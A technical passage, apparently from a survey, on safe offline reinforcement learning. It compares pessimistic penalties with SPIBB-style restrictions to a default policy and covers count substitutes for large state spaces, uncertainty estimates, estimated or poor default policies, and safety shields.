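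For a finite problem with deterministic transitions, Γ is roughly 1/√N, ignoring constants. If the optimal path has ten steps with 400 visits each, the loss is at most 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1, out of a possible return of 10. If one of those steps has only one visit, the limit rises to 2.9.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this requirement single-policy coverage, as opposed to all-policy coverage, where the data must support every policy the agent might consider. Jin and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit that applies to every method. For any algorithm, there is some problem and dataset on which the expected loss is at least a constant times the total uncertainty along the optimal path. Their proof covers problems with a linear structure, which include finite tables, and the upper and lower bounds match up to factors that depend on the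 horizon and the number of features.

Later work has refined the result. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a penalty that accounts for variance reaches a given accuracy with close to the minimum number of samples. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version for Q-learning, which updates its values one recorded step at a time without building a model. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) extends pessimism to tasks judged by their long-run average reward. Its proof also shows that, when the margins hold, the learned policy's marked-down estimate is a lower bound on its true value.

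*Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) suggests that pessimism may play no special role in learning from fixed data. Xiao and colleagues' result for a single state supports this, since optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules are equally good there by one worst-case standard.

### Close to optimal or no worse than the default

Jin and colleagues' theorem compares the learned policy with the best possible one, while SPIBB's theorem compares it with the default. If the data miss the optimal path, Jin and colleagues' bound is of little use, even if the default behaves well and the data cover it thoroughly. Steier points out that a pessimistic agent avoids thinly covered regions even if their true value is high.

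The argument of Jin and colleagues also works if other policies, including the default, replace the optimal one. The loss relative to the default is then at most twice the average uncertainty along the default's path. But this average includes the default's rare actions, which cancel out in SPIBB's comparison.

The difference is large in the example state. If the margin of error is 4/√N, the estimated values of A and B could each be wrong by 0.4, C by 2 and D by 4. The RaMDP agent with κ = 4 always takes B, and in the worst case within those margins it would earn 1.24 less than the default. SPIBB would earn at most 0.12 less, because its only change to the default is to move 0.4 of probability from A to B.

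However, pessimism makes weaker assumptions about how the data were collected. Jin and colleagues assume only that the data come from the environment in question. The collector may have changed policy along the way or even picked actions adversarially, whereas SPIBB's theorem requires data collected with the default policy.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two approaches in what they call relative pessimism. Their method scores each candidate policy against the policy that collected the data, using the value function that makes the candidate look worst among those that fit the data reasonably well. It then picks the candidate with the highest score. The data-collecting policy scores exactly zero against itself, so the chosen policy's score can't be negative. Cheng and colleagues prove that the chosen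 policy is therefore no worse than the data-collecting policy, however much weight the method gives to fitting the data. The proof assumes that the value functions considered include the true one, and it leaves out sampling error.

Ordinary pessimism improves on the old policy only if that weight is well chosen. In one of their experiments, run with ten random seeds, relative pessimism beat the old policy at weights from 0.01 to 10, while ordinary pessimism did so only within a narrow range.

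### Ten thousand runs on two problems

Scholl and colleagues compared the two families of methods on the river with the waterfall and on randomly generated problems with 50 states, using a default policy that achieved 90% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. They ran each method 10,000 times on each problem.

| | Mean performance | 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Random problems | Penalties lead | Restrictions lead when data are few; with more data only DUIPI overtakes them |
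| River | RaMDP leads; DUIPI does poorly | Restrictions lead |

Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which limits only increases in an action's probability, was the best restriction method on both measures. Greedy learning did worse than several of the safe methods even on average, and its worst runs on the river task were too poor to appear on the chart.

The one-state example suggests why the results divide this way. An agent that lowers the value of uncertain actions can drop a poor action it has rarely seen and put all its probability on the best remaining one, which helps in a typical run. A restricted agent keeps giving some probability to actions it knows little about. But the restriction still works when the estimates are badly wrong, whereas a penalty that is slightly too small lets the agent commit fully to an overrated action.

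Which method does better also depends on how good the default is. In Laroche and colleagues' experiments on similar random problems, greedy learning and RaMDP beat SPIBB on both measures when the default was only slightly better than random, because SPIBB stayed too close to the default on small datasets. With a near-optimal default, RaMDP had one of the best averages, but only the SPIBB algorithms were safe as measured by the 1%-CVaR.

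Penalties are also harder to tune. The best κ was 0.003 on the gridworld, 0.05 on Scholl and colleagues' random problems and 2 on the river. The river's larger rewards explain part of the jump to 2, but the best κ also differed between the gridworld and the random problems, which both give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. SPIBB's best threshold varied less, from 7 on the river to 10 on the random problems. Because Scholl and colleagues tuned every method in the simulator, their comparison understates the risk to a user with a single dataset.

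Restrictions can also fail when badly tuned, particularly if they don't depend on counts. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) tested TD3+BC, which trains a neural network to choose actions with high estimated value while penalising their distance from the recorded actions. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, with four training runs per setting, the average score fell from 66.6 under tight restrictions to 41.9 under looser ones and 19.3 under the loosest.

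Choi and colleagues then divided the permitted change into four smaller steps, each measured from the policy before it. This gave scores of 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4 over the same three ranges. The four steps made the method less sensitive to its setting, although many small steps can lead an agent to the greedy policy, as Nadjahi and colleagues warned. Measuring each step from the previous policy may not be the reason for the lower sensitivity, since a control version that measured the later steps from the first policy did about as well on average.

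### Bounds that a user could rely on

Scholl and colleagues also tested whether any method could give both a useful guarantee and a good policy. They returned to the river, with a default policy that scores 29.5, and chose settings for which each method's bound should hold in at least 99% of runs. They left out SPIBB because it would need two million visits per pair. They tested DUIPI and two versions of Adv-Soft-SPIBB, the repaired soft method, one with Hoeffding's margin of error and one with a margin based on the observed variance. The table gives the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs. The guaranteed minimum for Adv-Soft-SPIBB was 21.5 throughout.

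| Recorded steps | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Adv-Soft-SPIBB, variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Up to 50,000 steps, DUIPI takes the default's preferred action in every state and leaves out the default's occasional random moves. At 500,000 steps, its bound guarantees a substantial improvement of 7.7 over the default's score, while Adv-Soft-SPIBB's bound still allows a loss of 8. Halving Adv-Soft-SPIBB's budget raises its minimum to 25.5 but lowers its results at a million steps to 30.9 and 33.2.

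Adv-Soft-SPIBB does have the advantage that the user knows the bound before training. DUIPI's bound depends on the variance of the policy it learns, so the user finds out only after training whether there were enough data.

DUIPI's bound is also approximate. It treats each error's effect on the value as linear and assumes that the uncertainty about an action's value is normally distributed. It also ignores correlations, which can make its estimate of the variance too high or too low. If the estimated probability of one outcome is too high, that of another must be too low. These errors cancel when the two outcomes are equally good, but DUIPI counts both. When several actions lead to the same poorly known state, they share its error, but DUIPI treats it as several independent errors. Schneegass and colleagues found that ignoring correlations made a difference in a problem with six states and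 two actions but not in one with 18 states and four actions.

DUIPI starts from a prior distribution over the transition probabilities, which gives even unvisited state-action pairs an estimated value. Scholl and colleagues found that it sometimes chose these pairs in practice, so they added a rule that sets the probability of choosing unvisited actions to zero wherever possible. The rule improved performance considerably, and all their reported results use it.

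The bounds held in every run, so the approximations did no visible harm on this river. But DUIPI had done poorly on the same river in the ordinary comparison, and Scholl and colleagues attributed this to its variance estimates. Its best setting in that comparison was ξ = 0.5, a confidence of only 69%. Raising the confidence in the bound test from 99% to 99.9% made no difference at a million steps. At 500,000 steps it reduced the 1%-CVaR from 37.7 to 35.4, and with fewer steps DUIPI only repeated the default's preferred actions.

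## What replaces counts when there are too many states to count?

Almost every method described so far depends on the visit count N(s, a), which is informative only if states repeat. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) points out that in large problems an agent rarely visits a state more than once, so nearly every state has a count of zero. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and a robot's position measured to many decimal places practically never recurs. If no state repeats, each state-action pair in the dataset has a count of one, and the pairs the agent meets later have a count of zero. At any threshold above one, SPIBB would treat every pair as unknown and return the default policy.

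Dividing the measurements into cells helps only when there are few of them. The simulated helicopter from the Soft-SPIBB experiments has two position coordinates between 0 and 1 and two velocity coordinates between −1 and 1. Cells of width 0.1 give 40,000 states and, with nine actions, 360,000 pairs, so a dataset of 10,000 steps averages one visit per 36 pairs. Wider cells would each get more visits but would lump together states that need different actions.

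The substitutes for counts all let data about one state serve as evidence about similar ones. They differ in what they treat as similar.

### Adding up similar cases

When Laroche and colleagues extended SPIBB to neural networks, they used a count weighted by distance. A recorded step contributes to a pair only if it used the same action, and it contributes less the further its state sᵢ lies from s:

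Ñ(s, a) = Σ over recorded steps i with aᵢ = a of max(0, 1 − d(s, sᵢ))

The distance d is the straight-line distance between the two lists of coordinates. Suppose the dataset holds three steps with action a, at distances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 from the current state. They contribute 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, so the count for the current state and action a is 1.4. A fourth step at distance 0.05 adds nothing if the helicopter took a different action there.

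Many distant records can add up to a high count. Twenty steps at distance 0.6 give a count of 8, the same as eight exact repeats, even though 0.6 is more than half the width of the helicopter's map. The formula also assumes that nearby states behave alike. Two positions on either side of a thin wall are close, but moving forward has different results in each. Distance is an even worse guide between images, because a slight camera movement changes most pixels while a small new obstacle changes only a few.

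Laroche and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing a task where straight-line distance makes sense. The helicopter flies through open space, and its motion varies smoothly with its position and speed.

### SPIBB with a neural network

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that takes in a state and outputs an estimated value for each action. Training pushes each estimate towards a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Ordinary DQN sets the next state's value to that of its highest-rated action, so it inherits the greedy learner's attraction to overestimates. SPIBB-DQN uses this target instead, where s′ is the next state:

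target = r + γ · Σ over unknown a′ of π_b(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′) + γ · [ Σ over known a′ of π_b(a′ | s′) ] · max over known a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The next state's value is the return from following SPIBB's rule there, which keeps the default policy's probabilities on unknown actions and puts the remaining probability on the best known action. In the earlier four-action example, this value is 1.7, while ordinary DQN would use 3.0, the poorly supported estimate for C.

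Laroche and colleagues prove that in a finite problem these targets have exactly one consistent solution, which matches the values that SPIBB computes from its estimated model. The proof assumes exact values for every pair. It doesn't cover a network that approximates those values or a count based on distance, so the helicopter experiment had no safety guarantee.

The helicopter starts in one corner of a square with a random velocity and should leave the square as close as possible to the opposite corner. The reward is 6 for leaving at a distance of 0.1 from that corner, 0 for leaving at 0.25, and −1 for leaving much further away or exceeding the speed limit. The default policy came from a partly trained network with some randomness added to its choices. The experimenters trained 300 policies for each threshold and dataset size (10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 recorded steps), again on only 20 datasets.

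Ordinary DQN again did far worse than the default, with the lowest possible 10%-CVaR. SPIBB-DQN had a higher mean than the default at every threshold from 1 upwards, but a higher 10%-CVaR only from 8 upwards. A user who tuned the threshold on average performance could therefore choose one whose 10%-CVaR is no better than the default's.

An earlier trial on a single dataset suggests that thin data are only part of the problem. Ordinary DQN learned very different policies from the same 10,000 steps depending on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. SPIBB-DQN gave stable results at thresholds of 4 and above. RaMDP performed far worse than the default policy at every penalty tried.

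The counting was slow, taking about 20 minutes for 10,000 steps. The time grows with the square of the dataset's size, so 30,000 steps would take about three hours. The agent also has to compare each new state with the whole dataset while it runs.

### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Bellemare and colleagues get a count without choosing a distance. They start from a density model, which assigns a probability to every state based on the states in its training data. Let ρ be the probability of a state before the model trains on one more copy of it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model worked like a table of counts, with N̂ visits to this state out of n̂ in total, then

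ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving these two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For a state that accounts for three of ten visits, ρ is 3/10 and ρ′ is 4/11, and the formula returns exactly 3. The formula also works for an image that has never appeared before. If similar images have led the model to give it a probability of 0.002, and one training step raises this to 0.003, its pseudo-count is about 2. When the probability changes little, one more example adds little to what the model has learned, so the pseudo-count is high.

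Bellemare and colleagues tested this on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between 250,000 frames of waiting and 250,000 frames of walking, and they tracked the pseudo-counts of the starting position and the far side. The far side's pseudo-count was almost zero at the first crossing and stayed below the starting position's throughout. By the end, the agent had visited the start about 140,000 times and the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these true counts, and the ratio between them was also wrong. The far side's pseudo-count also rose slightly during the second waiting period, when the chicken never crossed, because the two scenes share features.

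Pseudo-counts were developed for exploration, where it is often enough that they rank states correctly by how often each has been visited. An agent with a bonus for low pseudo-counts consistently got through 15 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero. SPIBB's threshold also requires counts on the right scale, because a pseudo-count of ten could correspond to ten real visits or to thousands.

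Bellemare and colleagues prove that the ratio of pseudo-counts to real counts converges if the model's probabilities, and the rate at which they change, both become proportional to those of a table of counts. The ratio tends to 1 for models that are essentially such tables with some smoothing. Other models can give very inaccurate pseudo-counts even when their probabilities are correct. One example in the paper updates its probabilities by a step of n^(−2/3) after n observations, where a table would use 1/n. It learns the correct probabilities, but after a million observations its pseudo-count for a state with 100,000 real visits is only about 1,000.

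That error would make an agent too cautious, but the opposite error is more dangerous for an agent that defers. If training on a state leaves its probability unchanged, the denominator is zero and the pseudo-count is infinite, so a density network that has stopped learning makes every state look known. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which applied the method to a neural network that models images, notes that the theory needs the rate of learning to decay over time. The user therefore has to slow the network's learning without stopping it completely.

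### Errors in copying a random network

Another approach relies on the fact that neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those in their training data. An agent could measure its error in predicting the next state, but that error is also large wherever the outcome is random. A television showing static would look permanently unfamiliar. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, remove the randomness by making up a prediction problem with a fixed answer:

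1. Create a network f with random weights and never train it.
2. Train another network, f̂, to reproduce f's output on the states in the data.
3. For a new state x, use the error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² as the measure of unfamiliarity.

They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained f̂ on zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed, and then measured its error on new images of the other digit. The error fell as that digit's share of the training data grew.

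Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the target, a network that cannot represent the target, and training that fails to find a good fit. Only the first is epistemic uncertainty in the sense used here. Using a fixed target f with the same architecture as f̂ rules out the second and third, but poor training can still make a familiar state look new. A new state could also look familiar in principle, because an f̂ that copied f perfectly everywhere would have zero error on every input. Burda and colleagues reply that ordinary training did not generalise to this extent on the digits, but they observed this on only one dataset, so it may not hold elsewhere.

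The error also has no natural unit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes it as an unnormalised distance rather than a statistic about visits, and notes that how fast it shrinks with repeated visits depends on how the network trains. The inputs also need suitable scaling, because if the sensor readings vary over an unsuitable range, f may give nearly the same output for all of them, and the error then carries little information. Because f takes only a state as input, an agent that must decide which actions are unknown would have to feed in the action as well.

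### Disagreement and the halting state

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, with the training examples in different orders. Where data are plentiful, the networks should learn nearly the same thing. Where data are thin, nothing forces them to agree. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, train several networks f₁, f₂, … to predict the next state and measure the largest gap between any two of them:

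disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If four networks predict that a robot will move to 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.3, the disagreement is 0.3. The state-action pair counts as unknown if the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

The rule resembles the enumeration algorithm for KWIK learning, but enumeration is reliable only because one of its hypotheses is correct by assumption. An ensemble of four networks probably contains no correct hypothesis. All four networks also learn from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong answer.

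MOReL uses the signal to build a pessimistic model of the environment:

1. Train the ensemble on the dataset.
2. Label each state-action pair known or unknown by the disagreement.
3. Keep the learned predictions for known pairs, but send every unknown pair to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where every step has a reward of −κ.
4. Find the best policy in this altered model.

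When κ = 1, γ = 0.95 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, halting is worth −20, the lowest possible return. The method resembles R-MIN but uses disagreement instead of the count.

Halting happens only in simulation during training. The deployed policy can neither halt nor hand over control. If it reaches an unknown pair anyway, it continues with whatever action its network outputs, whereas an agent that defers would switch to the default policy. HALT also discourages the agent from going anywhere unfamiliar, including places where the default does well, and like R-MIN it gives no basis for choosing when every action is unknown. Kidambi and colleagues allow planning to start from an imitation of the data-collecting policy, but nothing keeps the final policy close to it.

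*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later method that ends the imagined run at an unknown state-action pair and gives no further reward, rather than imposing a large penalty. This discourages the agent from reaching such pairs only when continuing would earn positive reward. If the future rewards were negative, the agent would have a reason to seek out unknown pairs to end the run.

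Kidambi and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised MOReL that labels a pair known only if its predicted distribution over next states is certain to be within α of the true one. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Leaving aside errors in planning and in the starting state, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

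4γR_max · α / (1 − γ)² + [ 2R_max / (1 − γ) ] · average of γ^T

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value and T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown pair. At γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, this is 1,520α plus 40 times the average of γ^T. If α is 0.001 and the best policy stays on known pairs for 50 steps, the loss is at most 4.6. If it meets an unknown pair after five steps, the limit is about 32, which says little when returns lie between −20 and 20. They also prove that with enough independent runs from the data-collecting policy, the learned policy is nearly as good as that policy or better. The amount of data required depends on how rare its rarest state-action pairs are.

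The practical version does not meet the theorem's main condition, because networks can agree without any of them being accurate. The gap is particularly wide in the experiments, where the simulated robots move without randomness but the networks predict bell curves. Any bell curve, however narrow, is at the maximum total variation distance from a single certain outcome, so no pair would ever count as known under the strict definition.

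MOReL still performed well, with the best average score on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. A version without the halting state did well at first, but on several robots its performance collapsed after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, as the policy learned to exploit errors in the model. MOReL's estimated return never rose much above its actual return. Kidambi and colleagues averaged over five training runs per task, so these experiments cannot show what happens in the worst 1% of runs.

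Ensembles can also represent uncertainty about the reward function. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) use one this way and then look for a policy that is robust to the ensemble's less favourable reward functions. Their agent behaved cautiously in every test task without any task-specific safety tuning.

### Do the networks disagree when they should?

Several experiments in 2026 compared disagreement with the error it is supposed to predict. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. The robot plans with networks that predict how the scene will change, using features from an image network whose weights stay fixed. When the networks predicted one step ahead under familiar conditions, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the physical error, where 1 is a perfect ordering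 and 0 is no relation. Planners use such models to imagine sequences of steps, and over a sequence of 15 steps the correlation fell to 0.22.

They then changed the physics in the middle of a run. Each figure below is a ratio to the same run without the change.

| Change | Physical prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Block shoved by 80 pixels | 11.2 | 1.00, then 0.74 two steps later |

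An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which does not affect how anything moves, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the networks making little use of motion. A slippery floor changes how the block moves from one frame to the next. Yet when they replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, removing all the motion, the prediction error changed by at most a few per cent. The training data contained only one level of friction, so the networks could fit it without learning from the block's motion, and adding more networks of the same kind would not help. Visit counts also fail to detect this kind of change, as in the example of the dredged river.

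The error between the robot's prediction and the next image did react, doubling on the slippery floor. But the robot can measure this error only after it has acted, too late to veto that action. The study was limited to three networks and one task, and the networks were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model. The published model ignored motion in the same way, however.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published four-legged-robot model that uses disagreement among five networks as a penalty. Over 100 predicted steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. This is not directly comparable with the much lower figures for the block, because Singh pooled early and late steps, whereas Khan and Šiljak compared cases at the same step. Error and disagreement both grow along a sequence, so pooling raises the correlation. When Khan and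 Šiljak pooled their steps, the step count predicted error as well as disagreement did. On the four-legged robot, disagreement predicted error better than the step count did.

The disagreement was much too small. If it were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of errors would fall within it, but only 16% did at one step and 4.6% at 100 steps. One cause is that the five networks share most of their parameters, so their predictions can differ only through their small separate parts. Another is that the program feeds the average of the five predictions back to all of them at every step, which stops their differences from building up. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the 4.6% to 33%. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each prediction length brought the figure close to 68% on the published model, but the results were mixed on recordings that a model had not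 trained on. Singh did not train a policy, so how much these errors would hurt an agent's performance is unknown.

A threshold can work with a signal that only ranks cases correctly, provided the user can calibrate the threshold on similar data. But the ranking may fail on unfamiliar data, where an agent most needs the signal. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured a rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error of 0.678 in situations like those a task policy produces. Under random behaviour the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from no relation.

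### Uncertainty inside a safety critic

A safety critic is a network that estimates how much harm, measured as a numerical cost, will follow from an action. Underestimates are dangerous, so some versions push all the estimates up, which can make an agent too timid to do its task. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, push harder where the critic is uncertain. Their measure for a pair is

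u(s, a) = gᵀ ( Σ over i of gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI )⁻¹ g

where g lists how much the critic's estimate for that pair would change with each of its parameters, the gᵢ are the same lists for a batch of recorded pairs, and λ is a small constant. If the critic were a table with one parameter per pair, g would be 1 at the pair's own entry and 0 elsewhere, and the formula would reduce to 1/(N(s, a) + λ). It is an inverse visit count, extended to parameters that many pairs share. The upward push has weight log(1 + u), which doubles if the predicted cost is above average.

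On six simulated tasks, this critic had the lowest cost in three and the highest or tied-highest reward in four. On one task, where a car has to press buttons among hazards, Bethell and colleagues report that it reduced cost by nearly 40% compared with an agent that has no safety critic. The other two critics had lower costs on that task (5.96 and 5.57, against 6.01) but earned less reward. Bethell and colleagues offer no proof of safety.

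### Guarantees from the error of the whole model

Delgrange and colleagues do without a measure of uncertainty for each state. Their method, DeepSPI, learns online and limits how much each update can change the policy, so that the new policy mostly visits states where the agent has just collected data. The average error of its learned model on those data then limits what can go wrong. They prove that the true improvement is at least the improvement the model predicts, minus

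ζ = H · ( L_R / γ + K · L_P ) · [ 1 / (1/D − γ) + 1 / (1 − γ) ]

H is the average length of an episode, L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states, and K measures how sharply values can differ between similar states. D is the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability. D must stay below 1/γ, so at γ = 0.95 no action can become more than about 5% more likely in one update. ζ is 5.3 when D = 1.02, episodes last 100 steps and the combined error in the first bracket is 0.001.

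The theorem assumes that episodes end and restart, that the model's predictions vary smoothly from state to state, and that the errors are true averages under the current policy, not estimates from a sample. It needs no minimum count for any state-action pair, so unlike SPIBB's theorem it can apply to images. But it compares each policy only with the previous one, so a long series of permitted losses could leave the agent performing much worse than the policy it started from. An average error also doesn't show whether the agent's current state is unusual.

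The program that Delgrange and colleagues tested replaces the strict limit with a penalty like PPO's, because the limit is hard to enforce on a neural network. It scored higher overall than PPO on 57 Atari games with added randomness. They also tried improving the policy only on sequences generated by the learned model, the approach that depends most on the model's accuracy. That version learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was below PPO's.

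## What if the default policy is unknown, poor or unsafe?

SPIBB copies the default policy's probabilities wherever data are thin, so it needs those probabilities as input. A hospital has no table giving the probability that its doctors choose each treatment. Even with such a table, SPIBB would do no better than the doctors where it copied them, and their usual practice may be mediocre or dangerous.

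### Estimating the default from its own data

In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes fill in the missing table with observed frequencies:

π̂_b(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of recorded steps that start in state s. If doctors met a state ten times and chose a particular treatment three times, that treatment's estimated probability is 0.3. If a state never appears in the data, every action gets the same probability, so the agent acts at random there. An agent that knew the true default would follow it instead.

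The agent can still have a guarantee relative to the true default, but a weaker one. If the original method has slack ζ and failure probability δ, the version with an estimated default has failure probability δ + 2δ′ and slack

ζ + [ 2R_max / (1 − γ) ] · √( ( 3·|S|·|A| + 4·ln(1/δ′) ) / 2n )

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, n is the number of recorded journeys, and δ′ is a further failure probability that the user chooses. With 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ′ = 0.05 and rewards of at most 1, the extra slack after 2,000 journeys is 15.6. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 49 million journeys. Raising the count threshold does not help, because this term measures how well the data reveal the default. Without it, Simão and colleagues point out, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a guarantee relative to that policy.

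The proof compares the new policy with the estimated default, and then the estimated default with the true one. The first comparison treats the estimate as a policy that could have generated the data. This step is informal because SPIBB's theorem concerns a default fixed before data collection, while the estimated default changes with the dataset.

SPIBB did much better in experiments than the bound suggests. On random problems with a near-optimal default, over 250,000 repetitions, it did slightly better on average with the estimated default than with the true one. The estimate is noisy, so it gives the best action a higher probability than the true default does in some states and a lower one in others. The agent can plan a route through the states where the probability is higher and avoid those where it is lower. On small datasets, SPIBB's worst runs were worse with the estimated default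 than with the true one, but by about 100 journeys they were close.

On the helicopter task, Simão and colleagues imitated the default policy with either distance-weighted counts or a neural network that predicts the recorded action. Each cell gives the average score over 1,000 datasets, then the score that 99% of runs exceed.

| Policy | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True default | 2.27 / 2.18 | 2.27 / 2.18 |
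| Count-based imitation | 1.22 / 1.05 | 1.26 / 1.14 |
| Network imitation | 1.47 / 0.75 | 1.88 / 1.34 |
| Soft-SPIBB, true default | 2.99 / 2.31 | 3.54 / 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, count-based imitation | 2.66 / 1.51 | 3.45 / 2.09 |
| Soft-SPIBB, network imitation | 2.48 / 1.71 | 3.30 / 2.47 |
| RaMDP, which needs no default | 0.37 / −0.99 | 3.16 / 0.23 |

The count-based imitation scores only slightly more than half as much as the true default, but with 10,000 steps, Soft-SPIBB does almost as well using the imitation as using the true default. The risk is much greater with 3,000 steps. Between 20% and 25% of the Soft-SPIBB policies trained with an imitation did worse than the true default, compared with 1% of those trained with the true default.

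### What the records leave out

People also act on information that nobody records. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to patients who look frail, and the records don't mention frailty. The drug will seem to kill patients, and ten thousand recorded cases will make this false conclusion look well supported. A visit count can't show whether the treated and untreated patients were comparable. A policy trained to imitate the doctors has a related defect, because it gives the drug to the right proportion of patients but can't identify the frail ones.

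Statisticians call this confounding. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) looks for a policy that improves on the default even under unfavourable assumptions about the hidden factor. Its case study used the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a clinical trial at the same time, so the researchers could learn from the observational data and check the result against the trial. For various possible treatment effects, ordinary learning from the confounded records did harm, while the robust method could improve on the default. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) offers a similar check by estimating how much worse the new policy could be than the standard of care. A negative result means that the new policy is better. Such a check still depends on an assumption about how strong the hidden influence is.

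### When the default performs badly

Laroche and colleagues tested defaults at nine levels of quality, from 10% to 90% of the way from random behaviour to the optimum, on random problems with 50 states (25, according to their appendix). They started each default as a softened version of the optimal policy, then repeatedly picked a state at random and moved 0.1 of probability from the best action to another until performance fell to the chosen level.

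As the comparison with penalties showed, deferring is a handicap when the default policy is at the 10% level, although SPIBB caught up on larger datasets. At the 90% level, deferring is the only approach that stays roughly safe. The looser variant of SPIBB, with a threshold of 10, was safe at every level and dataset size, while RaMDP was unsafe in a large area where the default was good or the dataset was small.

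"Safe" here allows some loss. The experimenters rescaled performance so that the default scores 0 and the optimum 1, and they describe −0.5 as still good. That is a small loss if the default is at the 90% level, since performance falls only to the 85% level, but with a default at the 10% level the same score would be well below random behaviour.

The sweep changes two things at once, because each default both collects the data and serves as the fallback. A nearly random default is a poor fallback, but it tries every action often, which gives a greedy learner good data. The gridworld experiment with randomly collected data separates the two effects by keeping the old, decent default as the fallback. Greedy learning became safe there once it had enough data, but SPIBB still did better, so a decent fallback remains useful even when the data are varied. RaMDP lost its advantage over greedy learning,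 and it became harder for HCPI, which mixes a learned policy with the default, to improve on the default.

SPIBB's unsafe results in that experiment came only at low thresholds on very small datasets. One likely reason is that under random collection, a bad action reaches a low threshold as easily as a good one, and a few lucky results can then make SPIBB adopt it. A decent default policy mostly takes sensible actions, so when it collects the data, an action that reaches the threshold is usually reasonable.

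The poor defaults in the sweep were all erratic rather than consistently wrong. A hospital that always follows the same bad protocol produces records with only one treatment per state. SPIBB would return that protocol unchanged, and a greedy learner would have no evidence about the alternatives. Greedy learning's advantage over SPIBB at the 10% level is therefore little evidence about how the two compare when the default is consistently bad.

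### No worse than a dangerous policy

If a default policy crashes a vehicle on one journey in five, a new policy that crashes just as often is no worse, so it meets the definition of safe policy improvement. The new policy could even crash more often if its returns on the other journeys were high enough, because the guarantee compares average returns. Galesloot and colleagues therefore object that SPIBB puts no lower bound on how safe the resulting policy is.

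SPIBB can also preserve dangerous actions. If the default policy does something dangerous 1% of the time, the dataset may contain too few examples of it to reach the threshold. The new policy then keeps doing it 1% of the time, however bad the recorded results were.

One response is to favour what people usually do. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) applies this idea to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. It groups 48 clinical variables into 750 states and trades off survival against keeping to treatments that clinicians commonly used. This discourages untested treatments, but common treatments can still be harmful.

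Galesloot and colleagues instead have the user say what counts as danger. Their filter, called a shield, removes actions that could make the danger too likely. It works as follows:

1. The user lists the dangerous states, the target states, and the possible next states for every action. Only the probabilities are unknown.
2. The program estimates each transition probability from the dataset and puts a Hoeffding margin around it. It divides a total failure probability δ among all the transitions, so that with probability at least 1 − δ every interval contains the true value.
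3. It gives target states a value of 1 and dangerous states a value of 0, and works backwards. An action's value is the lowest average value of its next states that the intervals allow. A state's value is that of its best action.
4. It removes every action whose value is 1 − θ or less, where θ is the tolerated risk.

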